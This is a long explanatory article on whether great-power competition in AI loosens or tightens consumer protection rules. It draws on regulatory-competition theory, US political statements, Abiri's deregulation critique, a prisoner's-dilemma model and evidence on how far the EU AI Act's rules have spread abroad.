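# Does great-power competition in AI weaken or strengthen consumer protection?

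## What the question means and how strictness is measured

Great-power competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among major states over AI capability, markets and influence. The United States and China are competing for the lead, and the European Union and a number of other countries are trying to keep up. Consumer protection means stopping companies from selling people things that injure them, cheat them or spy on them. Ordinary people now use chatbots, image generators and AI companions, so the rivalry could affect how well they are protected, but it isn't obvious how. A government that fears losing might go easy on its AI companies. It might also decide that trusted products sell better abroad, or write its consumer rules for reasons that have little to do with the rival.

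On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration released a policy titled "Winning the Race", which treats AI dominance as a foundation of national security, as Ford reported in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). According to its opening lines, excerpted in the think tank CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". (The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* has "security" instead of "military".) The prediction about standards matters most here because it makes writing the rules part of what countries are competing for.

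China's side of the contest looks somewhat different. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. *US-China AI race* (2026), a report by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, describes two governments competing over models, chips, supply chains and partners in Southeast Asia while also looking for ways to manage the technology's risks.

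Some writers doubt that "race" is the right word. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) compare the American alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek's model in January 2025 with the alarm over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957, and ask how real the contest is. The answer matters less for consumer rules than one might expect, since a government may drop a rule because it believes it is in a race, even if it is not.

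### Consumer harms and consumer rules

A consumer-facing AI harm is harm to a person who uses an AI product offered to the public, or to a person whom someone targets with one. The following examples are hypothetical but describe common situations. A chatbot tells a user that two cleaning products are safe to mix when they aren't (product safety). A shopping assistant recommends a mattress as the best on the market and hides that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation (deception). A mental-health app sells its users' conversations to an advertising broker (privacy). A companion chatbot steers a conversation with a 13-year-old toward sex (children's safety). An airline's chatbot invents a refund policy, the customer loses $800, and the airline, the chatbot's vendor and the developer of the underlying model each blame the others (liability). Unlike the other categories, which are types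 of harm, liability determines who pays after any of those harms has happened.

The words "targets through" are included to cover sexual deepfakes. If a teenager's classmates use an app to make fake nudes from her photograph, she is harmed even though she never used the app.

Rules against harms like these are different from rules on developing the most capable models, such as a requirement to test a new system for its ability to help build weapons before releasing it. A legislature could scrap that requirement and ban companion chatbots for children in the same month, or it could supervise its leading laboratories closely and leave shoppers and teenagers unprotected. When a country is reported to have "deregulated AI", it is therefore hard to tell how consumers are affected without knowing which rules were removed. Some rules belong to both categories (a requirement to report serious incidents,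 for example, may cover both a weapons scare and a chatbot that encouraged self-harm), but most belong fairly clearly to one.

### Three measures of strictness

Suppose a country passes a law requiring companion chatbots to stop any role-play and show a local crisis line when a user talks about suicide. A company that does not comply can be fined up to 5% of its turnover.

How strict this country looks depends on the measure. Its rule text, meaning the wording of the law, is very strict. Its enforcement, meaning what authorities do, is close to zero. The agency in charge has six employees, and in two years it has opened one case, which it dropped. Delivered protection, meaning what users get, varies by app. The most popular app shows distressed users the crisis line every time, because its maker had already built the feature for another market, while a dozen smaller apps show them nothing.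 A world ranking would put the country near the top if it were based on rule text and near the bottom if it were based on the number of fines.

The measures can also diverge the other way. Users in a neighbouring country with no such law might still see the crisis line daily because the popular app's maker runs one version everywhere.

Scholars of regulation have tended to study the texts of policies. Holzinger and Knill (2004), in *Competition and Cooperation in Environmental Policy*, for instance, study only "policy output", the policies a government adopts. They leave out outcomes because many other factors intervene while officials put a policy into practice. That is sensible for a theory of what legislatures do, but policy output is a poor guide to whether a user is safe. Studying only texts can also miss a loosening of enforcement. The political scientist Gareth Porter suspected that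 rapidly industrialising countries respond to competition by failing to enforce environmental standards they already have. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002) summarises his argument and points out that he had no systematic evidence for it, but a study of statutes alone could not test it.

### How rules spread, sink or fail to appear

Regulatory competition occurs when governments set rules after considering how other governments' rules affect business and investment. The term applies whether the rules become stricter or looser.

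The pessimistic version comes from American company law. A company in the United States can get its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any state and do business in all of them. In 1890 New Jersey began offering permissive charters for low fees, and Delaware copied the idea. After New Jersey tightened its law under Governor Woodrow Wilson, Delaware became the legal home of most large American corporations. Justice Louis Brandeis criticised this competition between states in a 1933 Supreme Court opinion, and the legal scholar William Cary revived the criticism in 1974. Critics of free trade later applied the "Delaware effect" to competition between countries.

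Roe (2003) disputes that reading of Delaware. In *Delaware's Competition*, he argues that the state's main competitive pressure comes from the federal government, which takes over an issue, or threatens to, whenever the issue is big enough. It can do so through preemption, in which national law overrides state law on the same matter. If Roe is right, even the textbook case of a race between equals depends a good deal on politics inside one country.

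In a race to the bottom, governments lower standards in turn because each fears losing out to a laxer rival. Holzinger and Knill express this statistically as a fall in both the average strictness and the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely countries differ. For example, three countries might score 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 for how strictly they make chatbot companies check users' ages, an average of 5. If the scores move to 2, 2 and 3, the average drops to about 2.3 and the countries bunch together, which is a race to the bottom. A move to 7, 8 and 8 would be a race to the top.

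If the scores instead fall to 0, 4 and 7, every country has loosened its rules, but the countries are slightly further apart than before. Vogel and Kagan would still allow this to be called a race, since some countries may loosen their rules quickly while others barely change theirs. This broader reading suits AI better, because loosening that starts in Washington need not leave the United States and China with equally strict rules. On either reading, the scores can't establish why a country loosened its rules. A newly elected government may cut consumer rules out of conviction, without considering a rival, and the average score will still fall.

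Regulatory chill, in which governments delay rules, dilute them or never propose them for fear of falling behind, is harder to see because nothing is repealed. Neumayer (2001), in *Do countries fail to raise environmental standards?*, uses the term more narrowly, for countries that fail to raise environmental standards because they fear that capital will leave. Neumayer acknowledges that this is hard to prove. The claim concerns what would otherwise have happened, so systematic statistics are nearly impossible to collect, and the evidence has to come from the record of particular decisions. Occasionally that record is explicit. When the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon dioxide and energy in 1992, the first article of the draft made the tax conditional on other rich countries introducing something similar. The tax had still not been introduced eight years later.

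Fear of losing competitiveness can chill regulation even when the fear is unfounded. Vogel and Kagan describe a related "political drag", in which a country's standards improve over time but stay below what its citizens want because officials worry, perhaps needlessly, about competitiveness. This possibility makes stricter rules weaker evidence against the pessimists' view than they first seem.

The optimistic version also began with an American state, California. In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel argued that trade can raise consumer and environmental standards, and he called the movement of rules towards those of a stricter jurisdiction the California effect. When a large, rich market sets a strict rule, foreign firms that want to sell there redesign their products to comply. Those firms then have reason to want the same rule at home, where it would let them make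 one product instead of two and would burden domestic competitors that had not adapted. Environmentalists already want the rule, so the exporters end up allied with people who usually oppose them. Vogel and Kagan add another channel, which they take from the law professor Peter Swire. Once firms have met a strict standard somewhere, nobody can easily claim that meeting it is impossible or ruinous.

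Car emissions are the standard example. California tightened its limits, and most other American states soon followed. Holzinger and Knill attribute much of this to the expense of licensing a car, which gives manufacturers a strong reason to avoid repeating the procedure.

The law professor Anu Bradford applied the argument to the EU. *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) describes how EU rules spread abroad without treaties or other countries' cooperation. A shorter version, *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014), separates two forms of the effect. It is de facto when firms apply EU rules to their business worldwide, whatever local law requires, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law. Bradford thinks earlier writers paid too much attention to formal copying, which often never happens. In the terms used above, delivered protection can rise in other countries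 even if their rule text doesn't change.

Bradford also differs with the political scientist Daniel Drezner about what happens when great powers disagree about a rule. Drezner held that rival standards emerge and each side recruits allies. Bradford replies that the stricter power prevails despite the disagreement under certain conditions, including a big market and a product that is costly to split into versions.

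### Rules that a company can move away from

Whether a rule tends to weaken or spread to other places depends heavily on what it regulates. A market-access rule, such as a limit on lead in toys, is one a product must meet to be sold in a place, no matter where it was made. A process rule governs how or where a firm makes something, and the firm can escape it by moving production.

A steel beam is the same whether the furnace that made it had no pollution controls or the most expensive ones, as the political scientist Fritz Scharpf observed in a passage that Vogel and Kagan quote. Buyers can't tell the difference and have little reason to care. A country that requires filters therefore raises its own steelmakers' costs but not those of their foreign competitors, and its government comes under pressure to relax the rule. A limit on lead in toys creates much less of this pressure, because a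 manufacturer that moves to a country without a limit still can't sell leaded toys in the country it left. Bradford makes the same point about consumer markets in general, noting that consumers stay where they are even when capital leaves or a ship changes its flag.

Most consumer rules for AI are market-access rules. If Italy requires chatbots to show a crisis line to users in Italy, developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou have the same duty, and neither can avoid it by moving its engineers. A cap on the electricity a data centre may draw is a process rule, which a developer can avoid by building the data centre elsewhere. Privacy law includes both kinds. A ban on selling users' conversations applies based on where the users are, while a restriction on the data companies may use for training might, depending on its drafting, apply only where the training takes place.

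The distinction removes one reason for governments to loosen consumer rules, but several remain. Companies can stay out of a market altogether. Bradford notes that EU rules on scrapping old cars hardly affected American carmakers because they sold almost no cars in Europe. Holzinger and Knill expect product standards to rise only where a strict country can legally exclude goods that fail them, and where the convenience of a single standard outweighs the savings from a lax one. Software also makes it easy to geofence, or give users different versions or protections depending on their location. A chatbot company may be able to do this with a setting instead of the second production line a carmaker would need.

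Earlier writers on trade were mostly concerned that investment might leave. A government in an AI race may also fear that compliance will slow its leading companies down, or take engineers away from the next model, even though those companies have no intention of leaving. A market-access rule does nothing to ease that fear.

### Where the views part

People who think rivalry weakens consumer protection expect governments to repeal rules, enforce them weakly or never write them while a competitor seems to be gaining. Those who think rivalry strengthens protection expect states to compete for markets and trust as well as capability, and expect companies that must satisfy the strictest large market to apply its standards elsewhere too. A third view is that domestic politics determines the rules, through scandals, parents, courts, elections and lobbying, and that foreign rivalry mostly gives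 people arguments for positions they already held.

All three views can plausibly explain a single law, so it is more useful to compare them on questions that evidence can help answer. Do governments loosen their rules, or enforce them less, when competitors do? Do exporters that have met a strict foreign standard sell products that meet it at home, or lobby for it there? Do digital firms give every user the strictest version of a protection, or limit it by location? Pollution control, cars, chemicals and data privacy offer decades of evidence on these questions. Government action on AI products tests the three views most directly, but the record covers only a few years.

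## The case that rivalry weakens consumer protection

Two groups that agree on little else expect competition with China to loosen AI rules. The first, made up mostly of American officials and technology executives, wants looser rules because it thinks the United States would lose its lead under strict ones. The second expects governments to loosen their rules for that reason and thinks they will gain little or nothing.

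### The argument for a light touch

Vice President JD Vance gave a well-known version of the argument on February 11, 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity instead of AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act and its rules on taking down content, and about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He said the GDPR makes small firms either pay endless legal costs or risk massive fines, and that some block European users to avoid the choice.

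Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made a more historical argument three months later at a hearing he chaired. In the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz says that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and recommends treating AI as Congress treated the early internet. In the 1990s Congress deregulated telecommunications and passed a temporary moratorium on internet taxes, and American technology companies boomed. European countries regulated heavily. Cruz pointed out that the two economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50% larger. But he credited nearly all of that difference to technology and the shale boom. Internet policy didn't cause the shale boom, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effects of regulation.

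Cruz then asked his witnesses how harmful it would be to require government approval before companies release AI systems. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said it would be "disastrous".

OpenAI and Google had already made similar arguments in March 2025, in comments to the White House on a national AI plan. The law professor Gilad Abiri quotes both in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained that state AI laws could damage competitiveness and national security. Google wrote that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition, and asked for a federal law to override state laws on the most capable models.

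In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025, President Trump calls technological dominance a "national security imperative". The plan also says that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", as quoted in the trade publication Construction Dive. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte (2025), in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, describes the plan's policy goals as nonbinding, so the plan did not by itself loosen any consumer rule.

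People who hold this view generally don't think they are sacrificing consumers. Altman told the senators that adults should have a lot of freedom in how they use ChatGPT. Vance argued that restrictions would unfairly benefit the companies that already dominate the market. Jon Decker, who runs the advocacy group American Commitment, made the same point in the Washington Examiner's *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026), accusing the AI company Anthropic of seeking regulation to keep competitors out. If Vance and Decker are right, strict rules would leave users with fewer products.

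These speeches and submissions are good evidence that rivalry has become a standard argument for looser rules, but weaker evidence that rivalry causes the loosening, since a company that wants fewer rules anyway will use whatever argument works best in Washington.

### A two-country game

A simple game shows how rivalry could weaken protection even in countries whose governments care about consumers. Suppose countries A and B both have strict rules, which gives each a payoff of 0. If only A loosens its rules, its companies pull ahead, so A gains g and B loses g. Loosening also harms A's residents, which lowers A's payoff by h. If both countries loosen their rules, the competitive gains and losses cancel, and each has a payoff of −h.

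| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −g, B: g − h |
| **A loosens** | A: g − h, B: −g | A: −h, B: −h |

If B stays strict, A gets g − h by loosening and 0 by staying strict. If B loosens, A gets −h by loosening and −g by staying strict. So when g is greater than h, A does better by loosening whatever B does.

If g is 3 and h is 2, A gets 1 by loosening its rules and 0 by keeping them when B is strict. When B is loose, A gets −2 by loosening and −3 by keeping its rules. B faces the same choice, so both loosen and get −2, although both would have got 0 by staying strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If h is 4 instead, loosening gives A −1 rather than 0 when B is strict, and −4 rather than −3 when B is loose. Both countries then keep their rules, and A would do so even if B loosened.

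The numbers are illustrative, and governments act on what they believe g and h to be. Suppose the true harm is 4, but a government treats h as 2 because the victims are scattered and the injuries take years to appear. It will loosen consumer protections. If both governments do this, both countries end up at −4. A government that overestimates g can make the same mistake.

Dropping a rule that forbids chatbots to engage in sexual role-play with children would do almost nothing for a country's position in AI. A chatbot company might gain some teenage users, but its next model would be no more capable, and while the rule is in force, foreign chatbots sold in the country have to obey it too. The harm from dropping the rule would be serious and easy for voters to understand. This looks like the case where h exceeds g.

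A broad liability law, by contrast, might make a developer pay for any injury its model contributes to, including injuries from products that other companies build on the model. The developer might then delay releases, buy expensive insurance or refuse to let others modify its models. A government could reasonably believe that avoiding these effects is worth a lot, while the harm from having no such law would be spread over many people and hard to trace. Here g could exceed h, or at least appear to. In both cases, the details of the law can change the answer. For example, a child-safety rule that makes every adult prove their age costs companies much more than one that applies only to users they already know are children.

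Some of the strongest advocates of a light touch draw a similar line. At the Cruz hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, said that Congress shouldn't overregulate but couldn't repeat the mistakes of the social media era, when children got hurt. Altman agreed that children need "a much higher level of protection" than adults. In Paris, Vance distinguished between stopping predators from preying on children online and stopping adults from reading opinions that a government considers misinformation. The most plausible version of the pessimistic view therefore predicts uneven loosening, in which broad, expensive duties are dropped before narrow protections for children. But a legislature may vote on many rules at once, and a national law that overrides every state AI law would remove the child-safety rules along with the liability laws.

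In principle, the two countries could escape the dilemma by agreeing to keep their rules strict. Abiri thinks the race makes such agreements harder, because each power worries that a binding limit will restrain it more than its rival. By his account, the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, binds them only to meet again.

The game's result also depends on its setup. Abiri cites a 2024 model by Keith Jin Deng Chan, Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime in which minimal regulation never maximises consumers' welfare, and strict regulation is the best choice when foreign competition is high.

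### Abiri's three premises

Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the deregulators' bargain of winning the AI race first and fixing problems later. He argues that the bargain makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies enough to matter in the race, and reaching the frontier first adds more to national security than hurried, lightly supervised AI takes away.

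In the game, the first two premises determine the size of g. If g would be 3 with a lead of three years, it might be only 1 with a lead of one year, and a country facing a harm of 2 should then keep its rules. The third premise adds security risks to h.

Abiri mostly describes governments making a mistake, although his title suggests a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each government is better off loosening its rules whatever its rival does, so neither can safely stop alone. If Abiri is right that loosening gains very little, a government could keep or restore its rules alone and be better off, whatever its rival did. The difference matters because persuading one government that it has miscalculated is probably easier than negotiating a treaty between the United States and China.

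Abiri's evidence for the first premise comes mainly from Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 over 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes this to falling costs, openly released models and researchers who change jobs. Companies can also work around a shortage of chips, as DeepSeek did when it trained a competitive model on the chips still available to it under American export controls.

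Those figures stop in early 2025. In December 2026 the best Chinese models with downloadable weights were still some months behind the strongest public American ones, which fits Abiri's claim that leads last months rather than decades.

A lead in customers may also last longer than a lead in capability. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Cruz hearing that the race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopts, and that whoever wins those customers first will be hard to replace. He gave the example of the Chinese company Huawei, whose equipment many countries used to build their telecommunications networks. A person whose chatbot holds three years of conversations might also be slow to switch, even if a rival's model has caught up. Abiri mentions this kind of lock-in as one of the deregulators' arguments, but most of his evidence concerns how quickly capabilities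 spread. For consumer products, lock-in may be the better reason to think that moving fast gives a lasting advantage.

On the third premise, much of his argument is about biological weapons and future systems that humans can't control, which have little to do with consumer rules. His discussion of near-term threats is more relevant. The tools that experts propose against foreign disinformation include labels that show where a video came from, disclosure of how platforms recommend content, and liability for companies that ignore foreseeable harm. Ordinary users need the same tools, since a label that exposes a foreign propaganda video can also expose a fake video of a bank manager asking for a transfer. When the same rule serves both security and consumer protection, it is hard to justify dropping it in the name of security.

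### Does regulation slow companies down?

The second premise, that rules hold companies back, has the most evidence. Companies say that compliance takes money that could have gone into research, that approval takes time, and that researchers and investors may leave for countries with fewer requirements.

The best-known reply is the Porter hypothesis. In 1995 the business scholar Michael Porter and his co-author Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that offset part of the cost of compliance, or even more than all of it. If a law makes a paint factory spend $1 million a year on capturing solvent fumes, and the factory saves $1.2 million a year by reusing the solvent, it gains $200,000 a year. The obvious objection is that a profit-seeking factory would have done this already. Porter and van der Linde answered that managers often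 miss such savings until a rule makes them look.

Rules could produce more innovation without making companies better off, since a factory can file more patents and still earn less. Abiri cites a 2013 review by Stefan Ambec and colleagues, who considered it "fairly well established" that stricter regulation leads to more innovation. On competitiveness, he cites a 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, who concluded that the effects of environmental regulation are generally small and that it can stimulate innovation in cleaner technologies. Their finding is more modest than Porter's and safer to rely on.

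A government that believes dropping its rules would gain little has enough reason to keep them, even if it doesn't believe they pay for themselves.

The finding may not fully apply to AI. Environmental rules tend to produce innovation that serves the rules' own aims, such as better filters. Similarly, a rule about suicidal users would probably produce better ways of detecting distress, which would help users but wouldn't give a country a more capable model.

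Abiri's evidence from outside environmental policy is less convincing. Britain's financial regulator runs a "sandbox", a supervised trial for new products, and firms in it got authorisation 40% faster than through the regulator's usual, heavier process. The US Food and Drug Administration cut its median review time for new drugs from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples compare a slower review with a faster one, and neither shows what would happen without any review. IBM's report that data standards cut its processing time by more than half is a company's account of its own programme. These examples support Abiri's narrower conclusion that the design of a rule matters a great deal.

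He also concedes that bad rules can be expensive. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. Ninety percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines. This is a good reason not to rely on reassuring averages. A large company can spread the cost of a legal department over millions of customers and a start-up can't, so a rule may do little to an industry's total output while removing the firms that would have challenged its leaders. Bradford, in a 2024 article that Abiri summarises, accepts that digital rules burden smaller firms but still attributes Europe's technology gap mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

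People who think rules slow firms can also draw a good reply from Abiri's own evidence. China's security assessment held back Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for roughly six months. Abiri's first objection, that leads in AI last only months, makes a lead seem less valuable, but it also makes any delay seem more serious. A six-month delay would be minor in steelmaking but, if he is right, could use up an entire lead in AI.

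How much a rule slows AI companies down depends on which part of their work it affects. When Altman told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous, he talked mostly about the inputs to AI systems: data, computing infrastructure and chips. Limits on training data can protect privacy, so his concern applies to some consumer rules. But a duty to show a crisis line, or to disclose that an advertiser paid for a recommendation, applies to the finished product, and a company can work on it while its researchers train the next model. The argument that rules slow companies down is therefore strongest against rules that hold up training or release, and fairly weak against most rules about how chatbots interact with users.

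### Rules that never appear

If rivalry weakens consumer protection, much of the effect may be regulatory chill. Abiri describes something similar when he writes that the race leaves constraints "deferred, diluted, or displaced". Chill is the hardest form of loosening to observe, though some kinds of chill are easier to see than others.

Dilution is the easiest to document because a researcher can compare a draft with the final law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, lost a licensing requirement between the draft and the final version. The comparison shows what changed but not why. Delay is harder to interpret. Abiri attributes the British government's postponement of its AI bill to worries that prescriptive rules would scare off investment. Yet according to the headline of the *Guardian* article he cites, ministers were planning a more "comprehensive" bill, and both explanations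 could be true.

If rivalry keeps a rule from being proposed, it leaves almost no evidence to study. At the Cruz hearing, Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, said he didn't think anybody even on his side of the committee was proposing "European style preapproval". He didn't say why. Democrats may have feared losing to China, or they may have opposed preapproval for other reasons. In 2023, Altman had suggested to a Senate subcommittee that the government license the most powerful models. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes the 2025 hearing as a notable shift in posture for him and some other industry leaders. By then the race with China was a bigger theme in Washington, but OpenAI was also a much bigger company with more to lose from regulation.

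One partial test would be to compare how the same legislature treats products that do and don't figure in the rivalry. If it acts within a year on dangerous e-scooters but takes five years to act on dangerous chatbots, fear of falling behind becomes a more plausible explanation for the delay. There could still be simpler explanations, such as legislators understanding scooters better.

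## The case that rivalry strengthens consumer protection

Some people expect rivalry to tighten consumer rules because countries in an AI race are also competing for customers. A company that wants to sell a chatbot in a rich foreign market has to obey that market's laws, and may then prefer the same laws at home. People may also be quicker to use AI they trust, in which case protecting them would help a country win. A government that distrusts its rival may restrict the rival's products.

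### Selling to strict markets

Vogel's California effect predicts that exporters that already meet strict rules abroad will lobby for the same rules at home. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found evidence consistent with this effect in the car industry.

On this view, rivalry makes foreign customers more valuable. Microsoft's Brad Smith told the Senate that whoever wins the world's users first will be hard to replace. If he is right, American and Chinese companies have more reason to accept a big market's terms.

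Bradford thinks a government that prefers loose rules can do little to counter the EU's stricter ones, because its exporters have to meet them whatever the rules are at home, and trying to outdo the EU with even stricter rules would move it further from the loose ones it wanted.

The argument assumes that large, rich markets prefer strict rules. The political scientist Miles Kahler, whose comments Vogel and Kagan discuss, thought this assumption was weak. Rich countries tend to want strict environmental and consumer standards, but in finance and telecommunications the United States may prefer looser rules and spread those. AI could follow either pattern. A chatbot's safety features look like a consumer standard, but Cruz and others in Washington talk about AI the way an earlier Congress talked about the internet.

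There is also less evidence that exporters change the law at home than that they change their products. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) considered lobbying by exporters a common way for American and Californian rules to spread, but knew of only one EU regulation, a scheme for managing companies' environmental performance, for which anyone had demonstrated it. They mention that some big technology companies called for a federal American privacy law after the GDPR. That fits the theory, but a company might also want a federal law to replace differing state laws.

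### One version or two

While the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on AI, Siegmann and Anderljung described two decisions a company faces when the EU adopts a strict rule. It first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant version of its product everywhere or keep a second, non-compliant version for other markets. A de facto Brussels effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant version elsewhere too.

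They extend Bradford's work into five conditions that make this outcome more likely.

- **Market size.** A big market is expensive to leave. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. It also helps if a few multinationals dominate the market, because they can all adopt a rule together without losing ground to one another. Google and Facebook, for example, applied an EU code on illegal hate speech worldwide.
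- **Strictness.** The EU's rule has to be stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respect, or there is nothing to spread.
- **Regulatory capacity.** Officials need the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them. The draft AI Act failed this test in one place, where it required training data to be complete and free of errors, which is close to impossible.
- **Inelastic demand.** Customers must keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or worse. The European Commission estimated that the Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing the systems it called high-risk, such as AI in medical devices or hiring software. A study that the Commission had ordered put the figure as high as 17%.
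- **The cost of separate versions.** The more expensive it is to maintain two products, the more attractive it is to sell one.

As an example of the last condition, with illustrative figures, suppose a chatbot company already has a strict version of its product for the EU and has 100 million users in a lax market. Giving those users the strict version would cost $50 million a year ($0.50 each), mostly for extra human reviewers. If maintaining a separate lax version would cost $80 million a year, the company saves $30 million by selling one version. If the separate version would cost only $10 million, the company saves $40 million by keeping two, and users in the lax market go without the protection.

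The money spent building the strict version doesn't affect the choice, since the company has to spend it to stay in the EU, but customers' reactions do. If people in the lax market find the strict version annoying and the company loses another $0.40 per user, the strict version costs it $90 million there, and keeping two versions is cheaper even if the second costs $80 million. If they like the strict version and spend $0.45 more each, its net cost falls to $5 million, and the company should sell only that version even if a second would cost just $10 million.

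Whether a second version costs closer to $80 million or $10 million depends largely on how early in development the two versions have to split. Siegmann and Anderljung call an early split "early forking". If a rule affects the data a model learns from, a company may have to train two models, which is very expensive. If the rule only requires a notice on the screen, the company can show it only in the country that requires it. Tesla did something similar when European rules on driver assistance changed, using a software update to reduce what Autopilot could do in Europe while leaving its cars elsewhere unchanged.

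Many consumer protections for chatbots, such as crisis lines and advertising disclosures, are added after the model is trained, so companies can easily offer them only in countries that require them. Protections built into a model during training are more likely to reach users elsewhere, but a company may still be able to satisfy the law with a filter that it applies only in countries with strict rules.

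### The forecasts and what happened next

Siegmann and Anderljung judged which parts of the Commission's 2021 proposal companies would apply worldwide. Their judgments on the parts that most directly affect consumers are below.

| Part of the proposal | Would companies apply it worldwide? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices, toys and machinery | Likely, if the requirements are new | Medical-device makers tend to sell one design everywhere |
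| Large general-purpose models | Likely for some | Compliance might require changes to training |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | Likely for some, but weakly | A notice is cheap to add everywhere and cheap to leave out |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Perhaps | The ban might or might not cover recommendation algorithms |
| Credit scoring | Probably not | Lenders already work country by country |

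They also expected other governments to copy parts of the Act, especially its requirements for high-risk systems. They thought China was more likely to do this than the US federal government, because Chinese lawmakers had often borrowed from European law. But they noted that copying may achieve little. More than a dozen countries imitated the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, which had not led to much litigation even in the EU.

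ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and the final law, adopted in 2024, went further than the proposal by adding duties for general-purpose models. According to Fudan University, these duties began to apply in August 2025. They cover the models underneath most consumer chatbots, where an early split is most likely to be necessary.

The EU's commitment to strict rules has weakened, however. By December 2025 it was considering proposals to defer the high-risk rules and narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data, according to Morgan Lewis's *The New Rules of AI* (2025). The Center for European Policy Analysis's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* attributes this change to Europe's worries about competitiveness. Bradford had predicted that any limit on the EU's regulatory power would come from within the EU, mainly through quarrels among its members. Foreign pressure may also matter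 more than Bradford expected. The Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* warns that the Trump administration may be more willing than its predecessors to retaliate against EU rules.

Few governments have copied the EU AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* identifies Peru as an exception but casts doubt on its ability to enforce its laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, uses European terms such as "risk" and "transparency" but requires no outside audit before a product goes on sale. Its maximum fine is 30 million won (about €21,000), while the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* lists South Korea and Japan among the countries that avoided the EU Act's stricter requirements, though people sometimes describe their laws as European-inspired.

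The evidence on companies is more mixed. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47% had headquarters outside the EU, which comes to roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. The Act also binds foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, so many of the 96 may simply have been obeying the law. And a company can cite the Act in its annual report without changing what users outside the EU get.

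Chatbots' privacy policies show a similar pattern. According to *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), providers still use the GDPR's terminology, but only the French company Mistral explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American firms have redesigned only their European services. Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning implies that firms will do this when a change is cheap to confine to one market.

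So far, most companies have stayed in Europe. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI studied 375 language models and found that 11% arrived late in the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% in Britain. They blamed the GDPR for most of the regulatory delays and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports their warning that enforcement of the Act could change this. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the four-percentage-point gap probably understates the effect of having such a law.

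In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected EU rules to have little effect on Chinese products because China's leading technology companies sold mostly at home. DeepSeek's models are now widely available abroad, including in the United States. Chinese developers that want European customers therefore face the same choice as their American competitors between selling one version everywhere and making a separate version for Europe.

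### Trust as a competitive advantage

Market access can raise standards even if the home government would rather keep them low. The argument from trust is meant to persuade that government that protecting people is in its own strategic interest.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a version of the argument in December 2025, when Congress was debating whether to override state AI laws. Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, argues that the winner of the race will be the country whose people use AI, which may not be the one that develops it first. Unlike China's government, America's can't order people to adopt AI, so American companies have to earn people's trust. If Congress overrode state laws without replacing them, families would lose protection from chatbots that encourage self-harm or produce sexual content for minors, and Americans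 would trust AI less. Dorsey doesn't object to overriding state laws if Congress passes federal standards first.

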